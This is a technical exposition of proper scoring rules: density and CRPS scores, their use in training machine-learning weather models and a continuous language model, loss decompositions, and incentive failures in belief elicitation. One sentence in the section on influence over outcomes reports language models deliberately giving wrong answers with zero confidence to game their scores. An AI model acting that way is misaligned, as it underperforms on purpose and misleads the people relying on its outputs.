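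### When the convex function fails

With finitely many outcomes, every finite-valued convex function G generates at least one proper rule. For densities, G may be infinite or have no usable subgradient.

The density 1/(x (log x)²), for x above e, has such a heavy tail that ∫ p log p is −∞. Someone who believes this density expects a logarithmic score of −∞ from every report, so they have no reason to report honestly. The quadratic score fails when a density's peak is too sharp. For the density 1/(2√x) between 0 and 1, ∫ p² is infinite, so an honest report always scores −∞, while a flat density on the same interval always scores 1. The quadratic score is therefore proper only among densities for which ∫ p² is finite.

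Ovcharov (2015), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Proper Scoring Rules*, gives an example of a missing subgradient. Let G(p) be the maximum of the density p, the continuous counterpart of the function behind the zero-one score. If p has a single peak at x₀, the tangent at p has height q(x₀) at any other density q. A score would require a function s(x) whose average under q equals q(x₀) for every continuous density q. No ordinary function can do this, because s would have to be zero everywhere except for an infinite spike at x₀. So G is convex, finite and continuous but generates no scoring rule at such forecasts.

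Uniqueness is also harder to establish. Every density is arbitrarily close to functions that are negative somewhere, where p log p is undefined, so every density lies on the edge of the domain of G. At an edge, a convex function of the kind Ovcharov studies has either no subgradient or infinitely many. Ovcharov therefore accepts only subgradients that are functions of the outcome with finite averages, and limits how fast or slowly the densities' tails can fall. Under those conditions, Ovcharov proves that the logarithmic score is the only rule that corresponds to Shannon entropy. The quadratic function avoids the problem because negative numbers can be squared, so it extends beyond densities and has an ordinary gradient.

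### One outlier and two rules

Suppose we fit a bell curve with variance 1 to the observations −1, 0, 1 and 10, and only its centre θ is free. The logarithmic score of each observation is a constant minus ½(y − θ)², so the best centre is the mean, 2.5. For the quadratic score, ∫ p² doesn't depend on θ, so we maximise the sum of the densities at the four observations. Setting the derivative to zero gives

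Σ_k (y_k − θ) p(y_k) = 0.

The best centre is therefore a weighted mean of the observations, where each observation's weight is its density under the fitted curve. With the centre at 0, the observation at 10 has e^(−50) times the weight of the observation at 0, so it moves the centre by about 10^(−21).

| Centre | Average logarithmic score | Average quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.67 | 0.159 |
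| 2.5 | −10.54 | −0.208 |
| 10 | −38.67 | −0.083 |

The quadratic score also has a second, lower peak near 10, so a hill-climbing algorithm that starts there will stop at the outlier. If the last observation were 2 instead of 10, both rules would give a centre of 0.5.

This resistance lowers precision when the model is right. For a large sample of n observations from the bell curve, the mean has variance 1/n. The variance of the quadratic fit is the average of u²e^(−u²), divided by n times the square of the average of (1 − u²)e^(−u²/2), where u is the distance from the centre. These averages are 3^(−3/2) and 2^(−3/2), so the variance is 8/(3√3 n), or about 1.54/n. The quadratic fit therefore has an efficiency of about 65%, so it needs about 154 observations to be as precise as the mean of 100 observations.

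Rules between the two lose less efficiency. Ovcharov notes that statisticians have studied the power family, which includes the quadratic score, for robust estimation. With φ(t) = t^1.25, each observation's weight is the fourth root of its density. The efficiency rises to 94%, and the fitted centre in the example is still within 0.0001 of zero. Using any of these rules makes sense if the 10 is a recording error, because it is then right to ignore it. If one value in four really is that large, the bell curve is the wrong model and its centre describes only part of the data.

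### Densities with an unknown constant

Some models specify a density only up to a constant factor. For example, a model might make p(x) proportional to exp(θx − x⁴). To get the density, we have to divide this expression by its integral, which has no simple formula. In many dimensions, such an integral may be impossible to compute, but computing the logarithmic or quadratic score requires it.

The Hyvärinen score doesn't. For a single number, Waghmare and Ziegel give it as the loss

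(log p)″(y) + ½ ((log p)′(y))².

Dividing a density by a constant shifts its logarithm by a constant, and differentiating removes that shift. The rule comes from the convex function ½ ∫ p′(x)²/p(x) dx.

To check that the rule is proper, average the loss over the true density q. Integrating the first term by parts turns ∫ q (log p)″ into −∫ q (log q)′(log p)′, and completing the square gives

expected loss = ½ ∫ q ((log p)′ − (log q)′)² − ½ ∫ q ((log q)′)².

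The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. The first is zero only if the two log densities have the same slope everywhere, which makes the densities equal because both integrate to 1. The integration by parts requires q(x)(log p)′(x) to approach zero far from the origin. Waghmare and Ziegel instead require the slope of log p itself to approach zero there, which would exclude the bell curve, whose log has slope −x. Ovcharov gives a condition that allows the bell curve.

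For the model proportional to exp(θx − x⁴), the loss is −12y² + ½(θ − 4y³)². The θ that minimizes the average loss is four times the average of y³, so computing it requires no integral.

The rule is largely insensitive to how a forecast divides probability between distant clusters. Suppose the truth is an equal mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −5 and 5, and the forecast gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.51, but the Hyvärinen divergence is about 0.000008, because the slopes differ only in the gap between the clusters, where almost no observations fall. Fitting a model with this rule is called score matching, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as the basis of the score-based techniques behind many recent advances in machine learning.

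### Data that repeat

Scores for densities can be gamed when exact values recur. Suppose a weather station reports whole degrees, and a forecaster thinks a reading of exactly 15 has a 10% chance. The forecaster moves 1% of the total probability into a spike one millionth of a degree wide at 15. If the reading is something else, this lowers the logarithmic score by only 0.01. If the reading is 15, the score is at least 9.2, compared with perhaps −2.3 for a smooth forecast. Every further tenfold narrowing of the spike adds 0.23 to the expected score, so no best report exists. The quadratic score can be gamed in the same way, since the original spike raises its expected value by about 1,900.

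Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, part of a 2005 PASCAL workshop. The theorem still holds because a distribution that gives a single value a positive probability has no density, so it lies outside the set for which the rule is proper. One remedy is to treat the outcome as one of a finite list of possible readings. Another is to score the cumulative distribution function F, where F(t) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most t. Scoring F also suits rainfall, which has a positive probability of being exactly zero.

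### The continuous ranked probability score

Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast F, and take

G(F) = −½ E|X − X′|,

where E denotes an average over the draws. This G is largest, at zero, for a certain forecast and falls as the forecast spreads out. To see that it is convex, note that |X − X′| is the length of the stretch of thresholds t that separate the two draws. A given threshold separates them with probability 2F(t)(1 − F(t)), so

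G(F) = ∫ (F(t)² − F(t)) dt.

At each threshold, the integrand is a convex function of F(t), and its Bregman divergence is the squared difference between the true and forecast probabilities.

The same G is also −½ times the double integral of |x − x′| against the forecast twice. Its slope at outcome x is therefore −E|X − x|, and the average of the slopes over the forecast is −E|X − X′|. The tangent formula gives

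S(F, y) = −½ E|X − X′| − E|X − y| + E|X − X′| = ½ E|X − X′| − E|X − y|.

With the sign reversed, this is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The continuous ranked probability score takes the squared error of F(t), the forecast probability that the outcome is at most t, and integrates it over all thresholds t. The score is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean.

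The first term is the average distance between the draws and the outcome. On its own it would reward false certainty, because the best report would put all the probability on the median. The second term rewards spread, which makes honest reporting the best strategy. For a forecast of a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, so the score can compare single-number forecasts with full distributions in the units of the data.

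The spike at 15 degrees no longer helps, since narrowing it barely changes F. In the outlier example, the CRPS gives a centre of 0.58. The observation at 10 still pulls on the centre, but the CRPS puts a fixed limit on the pull of any observation. When the bell curve is the right model, the fit has an efficiency of 3/π, or about 95%.

The derivation doesn't depend on the outcome being a single number. For a list of numbers, such as the temperatures in several towns, replacing |x − x′| with the ordinary distance between two points raised to a power β gives the energy score,

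S(F, y) = ½ E‖X − X′‖^β − E‖X − y‖^β.

The energy score is strictly proper for β between 0 and 2 if the averages are finite. At β = 2 it reduces to minus the squared distance between y and the mean of the forecast, which is proper but not strictly proper because it depends only on the forecast's mean. Gneiting and Raftery extend the construction to other negative definite measures of distance, such as the angle between two wind directions. If the distance is 0 for equal outcomes and 1 for different ones, the result is half the Brier score, up to a constant.

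### Estimating a score from draws

All these scores are averages over draws from the forecast, so we can estimate them for a model that can only produce samples. Take m draws x_1, …, x_m. The average of |x_j − y| estimates the first term of the CRPS without bias. The spread term needs more care. Of the m² ordered pairs of draws, m pair a draw with itself and have distance zero. The other m(m − 1) pairs each have an expected distance of E|X − X′|. Averaging over all m² pairs therefore gives, in expectation,

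((m − 1)/m) E|X − X′|,

which is too small. Dividing by m(m − 1) instead removes the bias and gives what meteorologists call the fair CRPS.

For example, suppose four rainfall draws are 0, 0, 3 and 9 mm, and 2 mm falls. The average distance from the draws to the outcome is 3. The average distance between draws is 3.75 over all sixteen pairs and 5 over the twelve pairs of different draws. Subtracting half of each from 3 gives a plain CRPS of 3 − 1.875 = 1.125 and a fair CRPS of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If the forecast is exactly those four values with equal weight, 1.125 is its true score. If they are a sample from a larger forecast distribution, 0.5 is an unbiased estimate of that distribution's score.

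This matters most in training, where each extra draw means running the model again. Suppose the true distribution is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a model learns the standard deviation σ of its own bell curve by minimising the plain CRPS. The σ that minimises the expected score satisfies σ² = r²/(2 − r²), where r = (m − 1)/m.

| Draws per forecast | Standard deviation learned under plain CRPS | Under fair CRPS |
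|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1 |

The fair score has a different flaw. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) points out that if every draw but one equals the observed value, the remaining draw can be anywhere without changing the score. With two draws, the fair score is ½(|x_1 − y| + |x_2 − y| − |x_1 − x_2|), which is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. Wide forecasts still score worse on average, but exact ties become more likely when a model trains with low numerical precision. Lang and colleagues therefore use an "almost fair" score that is 95% fair and 5% plain. With two draws, this would give a standard deviation of about 0.95 in the example above.

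### Weather models trained on the CRPS

Lang and colleagues work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts started from slightly different conditions. Many early machine-learning weather models minimised squared error, so they learned to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. Averaging many possible storms in different places gives a smooth map with no storm on it.

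The AIFS-CRPS model takes random noise as an extra input, so each run produces a different forecast. During training, the model makes two or four forecasts from the same starting state, and the almost fair CRPS scores them against what happened at each grid point. Lang and colleagues trained the finer version, with a grid spacing of about 30 km, on two forecasts at a time to limit computation. They then compared 50-member ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which has a 9 km grid, over eight months of 2024. AIFS-CRPS was better for most variables, typically by 5–20% in the lower and middle atmosphere, and its maps stayed sharp throughout the forecast. It did worse at high altitudes, which had little weight in the loss.

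The model joined ECMWF's daily forecasting on 1 July 2025, with 51 forecasts per run (ECMWF, 2025). In a longer comparison, *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) found gains of up to 25%, but the physics-based system remained better for wind speed near the ground. When Storm Hans brought as much as 446 mm of precipitation in a day to the southern Alps in April 2025, both systems gave early warning of an extreme event but underestimated the amounts, the machine-learning model more severely. Its ensembles were also too spread out for many variables. Lang and Magnusson think this is because the model starts from disturbances designed for the physics-based system, whose errors are larger.

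*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's FGN model, which is trained on the fair CRPS with two draws. The loss scores each location and variable separately, so it does not score the relations between locations. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of flooding and always flood together. A forecast that treats the floods as independent gets the same score for each town as the correct forecast, although it puts the chance that both flood at 25% instead of 50%. The energy score, applied to the two towns jointly, distinguishes the two forecasts, with expected scores of −0.427 for the independent forecast and −0.354 for the correct one.

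FGN nevertheless learned many of these relations, which Alet and colleagues attribute to its design. A single list of 32 random numbers drives all the variation in a forecast of 87 million values, and the model applies it in the same way everywhere on the globe. They suggest that, with so little freedom, the easiest way for the model to get every location right is to learn how the locations vary together. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that the design doesn't guarantee that a model will learn these relations.

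They compared FGN with GenCast, DeepMind's earlier model, on forecasts for 2023, using 56 members for each.

| What the CRPS measures | Average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single locations | 6.5% |
| Averages over regions | 8.7% |
| Maximum values over regions | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, from its two components | 4.8% |

The last three rows depend on relations that the training loss never scored. FGN also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones about as accurately three days ahead as GenCast did two days ahead. FGN is larger than GenCast and combines four separately trained networks, but a single smaller network trained for one step at a time still beat GenCast on almost every measure. FGN produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast because it runs its network once per step, whereas GenCast starts each step from noise and refines it repeatedly. Some of FGN's humidity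 maps contained faint honeycomb patterns from the network's internal grid, which may mean that 32 random numbers are slightly too few.

ECMWF no longer scores only single grid points. Its *AIFS ENS v2*, in operation since 12 May 2026, replaces the almost fair CRPS with a loss computed at several spatial scales. The first version needed a separate step to stop small-scale noise from building up over successive forecast steps. According to Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, the new loss replaces that step.

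### A language model without likelihoods

Sampling also allows a language model to predict vectors instead of tokens. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compress each group of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, from which a decoder recovers the tokens with more than 99.9% accuracy. Their model, CALM, predicts one vector at a time, so it needs a quarter as many steps as a model that predicts one token at a time. CALM generates each vector by passing random noise through a small network. Nobody can compute the probability density of the result, so CALM can't be trained by maximum likelihood or evaluated by perplexity.

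CALM trains on the energy score with β = 1, estimated at each step from eight model draws using the unbiased average over pairs. The encoder gives a distribution of vectors for each group of tokens, so the loss compares the draws with 100 samples from it to reduce noise. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) uses the same score, estimated from two draws, to train image generators.

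The energy score is less useful for comparing finished models, because its size depends on how the encoder arranges its vectors. The evaluation instead turns the draws back into tokens and uses the Brier score, 2p_y − Σ_j p_j². The chance that one draw x_1 matches the real text y is p_y, and the chance that two draws match each other is Σ_j p_j². Two draws therefore give an unbiased estimate:

1 if x_1 = y, plus 1 if x_2 = y, minus 1 if x_1 = x_2.

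The result is 1 if either draw matches the text, −1 if the draws match each other but not the text, and 0 otherwise. For the lamp, an honest model gets 1 with probability 0.648 and −1 with probability 0.208. The average is 0.44, the expected Brier score found earlier.

Shao and colleagues compute this for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, take the geometric mean of the four averages and multiply by 100 to get a score they call BrierLM. Each average is highest for the true distribution, and so is their geometric mean as long as all four are positive. Taking the geometric mean introduces bias, but this matters little with enough text.

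| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | Compute per generated token (10⁸ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Standard, medium | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Standard, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM, medium | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM, large | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
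| CALM, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

CALM's clearest gain is in generating text. Interpolating between the standard models suggests that one using 9.4 × 10⁸ operations per token would score about 7.5, a point below the largest CALM model. The gain in training is smaller and seems to shrink with size, since a standard model with the largest CALM model's training compute would score about 8.4. The compute saving comes from grouping tokens, because a version of CALM that predicted one token at a time used more compute than a standard model and scored lower.

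These comparisons depend on BrierLM ranking the two kinds of model fairly. Among standard models at different stages of training, BrierLM's correlation with cross-entropy was −0.966, so the two measures would rank those models almost identically. CALM can't be checked this way because it has no cross-entropy to compare. A model that never produced some rare but possible phrases would lose almost nothing on BrierLM, but its cross-entropy would be infinite.

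## Reading an average score and knowing when it misleads

Forecasters can have the same average loss for different reasons. One may know a lot about tomorrow's weather but overstate their confidence, another may know little but report their uncertainty accurately, and a third may have had easier days to forecast. The Bregman divergence separates these influences for every proper rule.

### Splitting the average loss

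Sort the occasions by what the forecaster said. For the occasions with forecast p, let c be the observed frequencies of the outcomes, and let b be the frequencies over all occasions. As the second step showed, the average score within a group is G(c) − D(c, p). Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, and reversing the sign gives

average loss = average of D(c, p) − average of G(c).

Now draw the tangent to G at b. Because b is the average of the c's, the tangent's average height at the c's is G(b). Each G(c) lies above the tangent by D(c, b), so the average of G(c) is G(b) plus the average of D(c, b). Therefore

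average loss = average of D(c, p) − average of D(c, b) + (−G(b)).

The first term is miscalibration, the gap between what the forecaster said and what then happened. The second is discrimination, how far the forecaster separated likely occasions from unlikely ones. The third is uncertainty, the loss from forecasting the overall frequencies b every time.

Murphy introduced this split for the Brier score in 1973, according to *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023). DeGroot and Fienberg extended it to all proper rules for yes/no events in 1982. Bröcker derived it for any finite set of outcomes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008).

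Suppose a forecaster says 0.8 on 50 days, of which 30 are rainy, and 0.2 on another 50 days, of which 10 are rainy. The frequencies in the two groups are 0.6 and 0.2, and the overall frequency is 0.4. For the squared error (p − y)², the divergence is (q − p)² and the uncertainty is b(1 − b), so

miscalibration = ½(0.6 − 0.8)² + ½(0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02,

discrimination = ½(0.6 − 0.4)² + ½(0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04,

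uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The average loss is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Averaging the daily losses directly gives the same figure, since 70 days have a loss of 0.04 and 30 have a loss of 0.64.

Under the logarithmic loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces the squared difference. The divergence between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.105, and the miscalibration is half of that, 0.052. The divergences of 0.6 and 0.2 from the overall frequency are 0.081 and 0.092, which average 0.086.

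| Loss | Average | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.220 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.240 |
| Logarithmic | 0.639 | 0.052 | 0.086 | 0.673 |

The forecaster does slightly better under both rules than someone who says 0.4 every day. Saying 0.6 instead of 0.8 would have removed the miscalibration and cut the squared error to 0.20, even with no better knowledge of the weather.

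A better-informed forecaster can still have a higher loss than a less-informed one. If the forecaster had said 0.95 instead of 0.8 on the same days, the miscalibration would have been 0.061 and the average squared error 0.261, which is worse than saying 0.4 every day. One forecaster is better informed than another if they can reproduce the other's forecasts statistically by adding randomness to their own. Bröcker proves that the better-informed forecaster has at least as much discrimination under every strictly proper rule. Their total loss is guaranteed to be no higher only if they are also calibrated.

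Zero miscalibration doesn't mean that every forecast was right, because we can't tell from the outcomes alone how the true probabilities vary from day to day within a group.

The choice of rule matters less for miscalibration than for discrimination. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that miscalibration under any bounded proper rule is at most a constant multiple of the square root of miscalibration under squared error, so if miscalibration shrinks to zero under squared error, it does so under every bounded proper rule. The loss that remains after recalibration (uncertainty minus discrimination) has no such link between rules. One forecaster can have a lower remaining loss than another under squared error but not under the spherical score.

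### Estimating the split without fooling oneself

Chance alone produces some apparent miscalibration. Even if a forecast of 0.8 is exactly right, the squared gap between it and the observed frequency over 50 days averages 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. The forecaster in the example has a squared gap of 0.04 in that group, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

The problem is worse when forecasts rarely repeat. If every forecast is a different number, each group contains one day, its frequency is 0 or 1, and the formula counts the entire loss as miscalibration. Analysts therefore often bin similar forecasts, but the result then depends on the bin boundaries. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) instead uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that the frequency of the event should not fall as the forecast rises. The method sorts the days by forecast and merges neighbouring groups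 wherever the frequency falls.

For example, suppose the forecast probabilities of rain on five days are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and it rains on the second, fourth and fifth days. The observed frequencies 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 decrease from the second day to the third, so the method merges those two days and gives both 0.5. The average squared error of 0.152 then splits into 0.052 − 0.140 + 0.240. Five days are too few for these numbers to mean much, but the procedure is the same for larger samples.

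The split also applies to the logarithmic loss, though a single mistake can dominate the average. In a comparison of solar-flare forecasts, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) found that one forecaster's average logarithmic loss and miscalibration were both infinite.

Miscalibration alone is a poor target. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) compared ways of recalibrating image classifiers using only calibration error. Their best method put each class's probabilities into bins and replaced them with the observed frequencies, without rescaling the results to add up to 1. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined this result. The table gives Resin's averages over seven models on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. Losses are multiplied by 100, and the uncertainty is 9 in every row.

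| Recalibration | Brier loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 | 95.1% |
| Bins, not rescaled | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 | 89.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, rescaled | 0.764 | 0.047 | 8.283 | 95.0% |

Binning cut the miscalibration by six sevenths but more than doubled the loss and the number of wrong answers. It gives every forecast in a bin the same probability, which erases the differences among them. Of the two methods, only the smoothed isotonic one was worth using, even though it improved calibration less.

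### Different questions, different averages

The uncertainty term depends on the events being forecast. In a desert where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain every day has an average squared error of 0.0475. That is less than a quarter of the 0.22 in the example above, even though this forecaster has shown no ability to tell rainy days from dry ones.

Gneiting and Raftery treat average scores as directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same situations. In a tournament where entrants choose their questions, someone may have a low loss because they picked easy ones. Timing also matters because a forecast made the evening before an event is usually easier than one made a week ahead.

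Meteorologists often try to correct for difficulty with a skill score. If a perfect forecast has zero loss, the formula is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average loss)/(reference forecast's average loss).

The reference is usually the long-run frequency. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the reference, and negative values are worse than it. If the reference is the overall frequency, skill is the difference between discrimination and miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. The forecaster in the example has a skill of 0.02/0.24, or 8.3%, under squared error and 5.0% under the logarithmic loss.

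Dividing by the reference's loss can make a proper score improper, because that loss depends on the outcome. Suppose the reference forecast for a single event is 0.2. Its squared error is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so the skill formula weights the forecaster's own squared error sixteen times more heavily when the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes the event has probability 0.5 expects a skill of −2.32 from reporting 0.5. They would maximize their expected skill, at 0.26, by reporting about 0.06.

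*Kairosis* (2024) notes that when yes/no events are scored one at a time, skill scores built on the Brier or logarithmic score are strictly proper only if the reference forecast is 0.5, which has the same loss whether or not the event happens.

Murphy showed in 1973 that the incentive to misreport weakens when the skill score is computed from averages over many forecasts, and that the score is approximately strictly proper with about 100 forecasts or more. The incentive weakens because one outcome then barely changes the denominator. If the event above is one of 100, and the reference's total loss on the other 99 is 15.84, which is the expected total when the reference is right, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 does best by reporting 0.491. Scorers can remove the incentive entirely by dividing by a number fixed in advance, or by subtracting the reference's loss instead of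 dividing by it.

For density forecasts, skill scores based on the logarithmic loss also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose two temperature forecasts have average logarithmic losses of 2.0 and 2.5 when the unit is a degree. The first has a skill of 20% relative to the second. Measuring in tenths of a degree adds log 10, about 2.3, to both losses, and the skill falls to 10%. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) traces this to the lack of a meaningful zero, since a perfect density forecast has no finite expected score.

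### Is the difference larger than the noise?

Suppose a rival forecast the same 100 days, saying 0.6 on the 50 days when the first forecaster said 0.8 and matching the first forecaster's 0.2 on the other 50. The rival's average squared error is 0.20, which is 0.02 lower than the first forecaster's. We can judge that gap by taking the difference in loss on each day.

| Days | Number | First forecaster's loss | Rival's loss | Difference |
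|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 against 0.6, rain | 30 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 0.8 against 0.6, dry | 20 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Both said 0.2 | 50 | Same | Same | 0 |

The mean difference is 0.02, and the standard deviation of the 100 differences is 0.141. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.014. A rough 95% interval, two standard errors either way, runs from −0.008 to 0.048. It includes zero, so we can't tell from these data which forecaster is better. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the gap would reach two standard errors after about 200 days in total.

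The two forecasters' losses need to be paired by day. Treating them as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.033, more than twice the paired value, because it would count variation in difficulty between days as noise even though both forecasters faced the same days.

The 30 rainy days out of 50 show clearly that 0.8 was wrong, but not that 0.6 was better. Under squared error the two forecasts are equally good if the true frequency is 0.7, and 30 is not far enough from the 35 rainy days expected at that frequency to rule it out.

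The calculation assumes that the daily differences are independent. If the weather came in two-day spells, with the same forecasts and outcome on both days, the 100 days would contain only 50 independent observations, and the standard error would rise to 0.020. Waghmare and Ziegel list several tests for comparing forecasters. The one by Diebold and Mariano allows for dependence between nearby days, and newer ones by Henzi and Ziegel and by Choe and Ramdas stay valid even if the analyst checks the results repeatedly as they come in.

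### When honesty stops paying

Proper scoring rules elicit honest forecasts on the assumption that forecasters maximise their expected score, have no other stake in the outcome, and cannot influence it.

**Risk aversion.** Suppose a forecaster earns $100 minus $100 times the squared error, and believes rain has probability 0.8. An honest report pays $96 if it rains and $36 if it doesn't. If the forecaster values money by its square root, the best report is about 0.74, which pays $93.08 or $45.68. This lowers expected pay by 40 cents but narrows the gap between the two payments. Holt (2026) points out in *Belief elicitation and learning* that a report of one half removes the risk completely, since it pays $75 either way.

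Paying this forecaster less, as is often suggested, doesn't reduce the bias. Dividing every payment by 100 divides every square root by 10, so the best report is still 0.74. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, cite a proof that small stakes reduce the bias only for people whose relative risk aversion grows with the amount at stake.

A payer who knows the square-root rule can undo it by paying in proportion to the square of the score. But people may also distort the probabilities. Carvalho (2015) shows in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* that such people will report the distorted weights even when the payments exactly fit their attitude to money. With the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to experimental choices in 1992, and a rule that never charges the forecaster money, a belief of 0.1 would produce a report of about 0.29.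 Schlag and colleagues describe correcting for both distortions afterwards by asking the same person about events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, and seeing how far the reports stray from those probabilities.

Another remedy, from Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), is to have the score determine the probability of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. The method requires a bounded score, so it can't use the logarithmic score.

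Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, prefers a list of 100 choices. In row k, the forecaster chooses between a prize if it rains and a k% chance of the same prize. The payer then picks one row at random and carries out the forecaster's choice. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.8 should choose the rain prize in the first 80 rows and the lottery after that. If the forecaster switches at probability p, the chance of winning is close to 1 − ½(1 − p)² when it rains and ½(1 − p²) when it doesn't. These are the tangent scores for G(p) = ½(1 + p²), so the list is a proper scoring rule. Its advantage is that the forecaster only has to make the better choice in each row, without averaging over the whole list.

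In a winner-takes-all contest, forecasters maximise their chance of coming first, which can favour a dishonest report. Suppose two entrants have one question left, the lowest total squared error wins, and one entrant trails by 0.30. Both believe the event has probability 0.7, and the leader reports 0.7. If the trailing entrant also reports 0.7, the gap stays the same and they lose for certain. If they instead report 0.4, which implies that the event is unlikely, they have a 30% chance of winning. They win if the event fails to happen, because their error is then 0.16 and the leader's is 0.49, a difference large enough to close the gap.

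Paying every entrant according to their own score removes the incentive. If there must be a single prize, the organiser can draw the winner by lottery. With scores between 0 and 1 and n entrants, give each a chance of

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

These chances add up to 1, and each rises linearly with the entrant's own score, so entrants again do best by reporting their true beliefs. The drawback is that skill has little effect on the chances. Two entrants with average scores of 0.80 and 0.78 would have chances of 51% and 49%.

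A proper score may not keep forecasters honest when their reports affect other things they care about, because the average loss from a false report, D(q, p), is often small. Under the payments above, a manager who thinks a project has a 60% chance of success loses $4 on average by reporting 80%. If the higher figure secures the project's funding, a $4 loss will not deter the manager from exaggerating.

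People with a stake in the outcome may also hedge. A farmer who loses money when it rains can use the forecast as insurance by overstating the chance of rain. Schlag and colleagues report that many subjects hedged in a simple coordination game where the opportunity was obvious, but not in a more complicated game. To prevent hedging, experimenters can pay for either the decision or the forecast, chosen at random, or ask about a different player whose choice doesn't affect the subject's earnings. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) identifies which questions an experimenter can pay for without changing the best action in the original decision.

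**Influence over the outcome.** A forecaster who can affect an event may gain by making it more predictable. Some language models did this by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose that publishing a probability r that a bank will fail makes the actual probability of failure 0.1 + 0.8r. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the probability it creates, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an expected squared error of 0.10. Keeping the forecast secret until the event is over prevents it from affecting the outcome, but the forecaster can still influence the event.

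### What happens when people are paid for their beliefs

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule in a setting where they knew the right answer. They told students the chance that a random draw would select a red urn, then asked them to report that chance. The score determined the chance of winning $8. The researchers told every group that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning, but showed only some groups the numbers behind that claim.

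| What participants saw | False reports, all chances | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Winning chances for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the incentives made participants report less truthfully, and their errors leaned towards 50%. The payment structure may explain why. When the true chance of red is 0.8, moving the report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The gain looks three times as large as the loss, but red is four times as likely as blue, so the move lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, worth 8 cents. That one-point drop equals the square of the 0.1 error in the report. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

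The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Without the figures, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original. With the figures, the difference disappeared. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the pull towards the centre in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, but they reanalysed Danz and colleagues' data rather than running a new experiment.

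In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found larger errors under the binarized rule than when they simply asked people without paying for accuracy. A mechanism closely related to Healy's list also did worse than unpaid questions, though by less. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort.

In other experiments, payment improved people's reports. *Belief elicitation* compared unpaid reports with five paid methods in a two-player game. Paid reports predicted people's own choices better than unpaid reports did, and the paid methods did not differ from one another. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a study by Atanasov and colleagues in which paying people by the Brier score made their reports about unlikely events more accurate.

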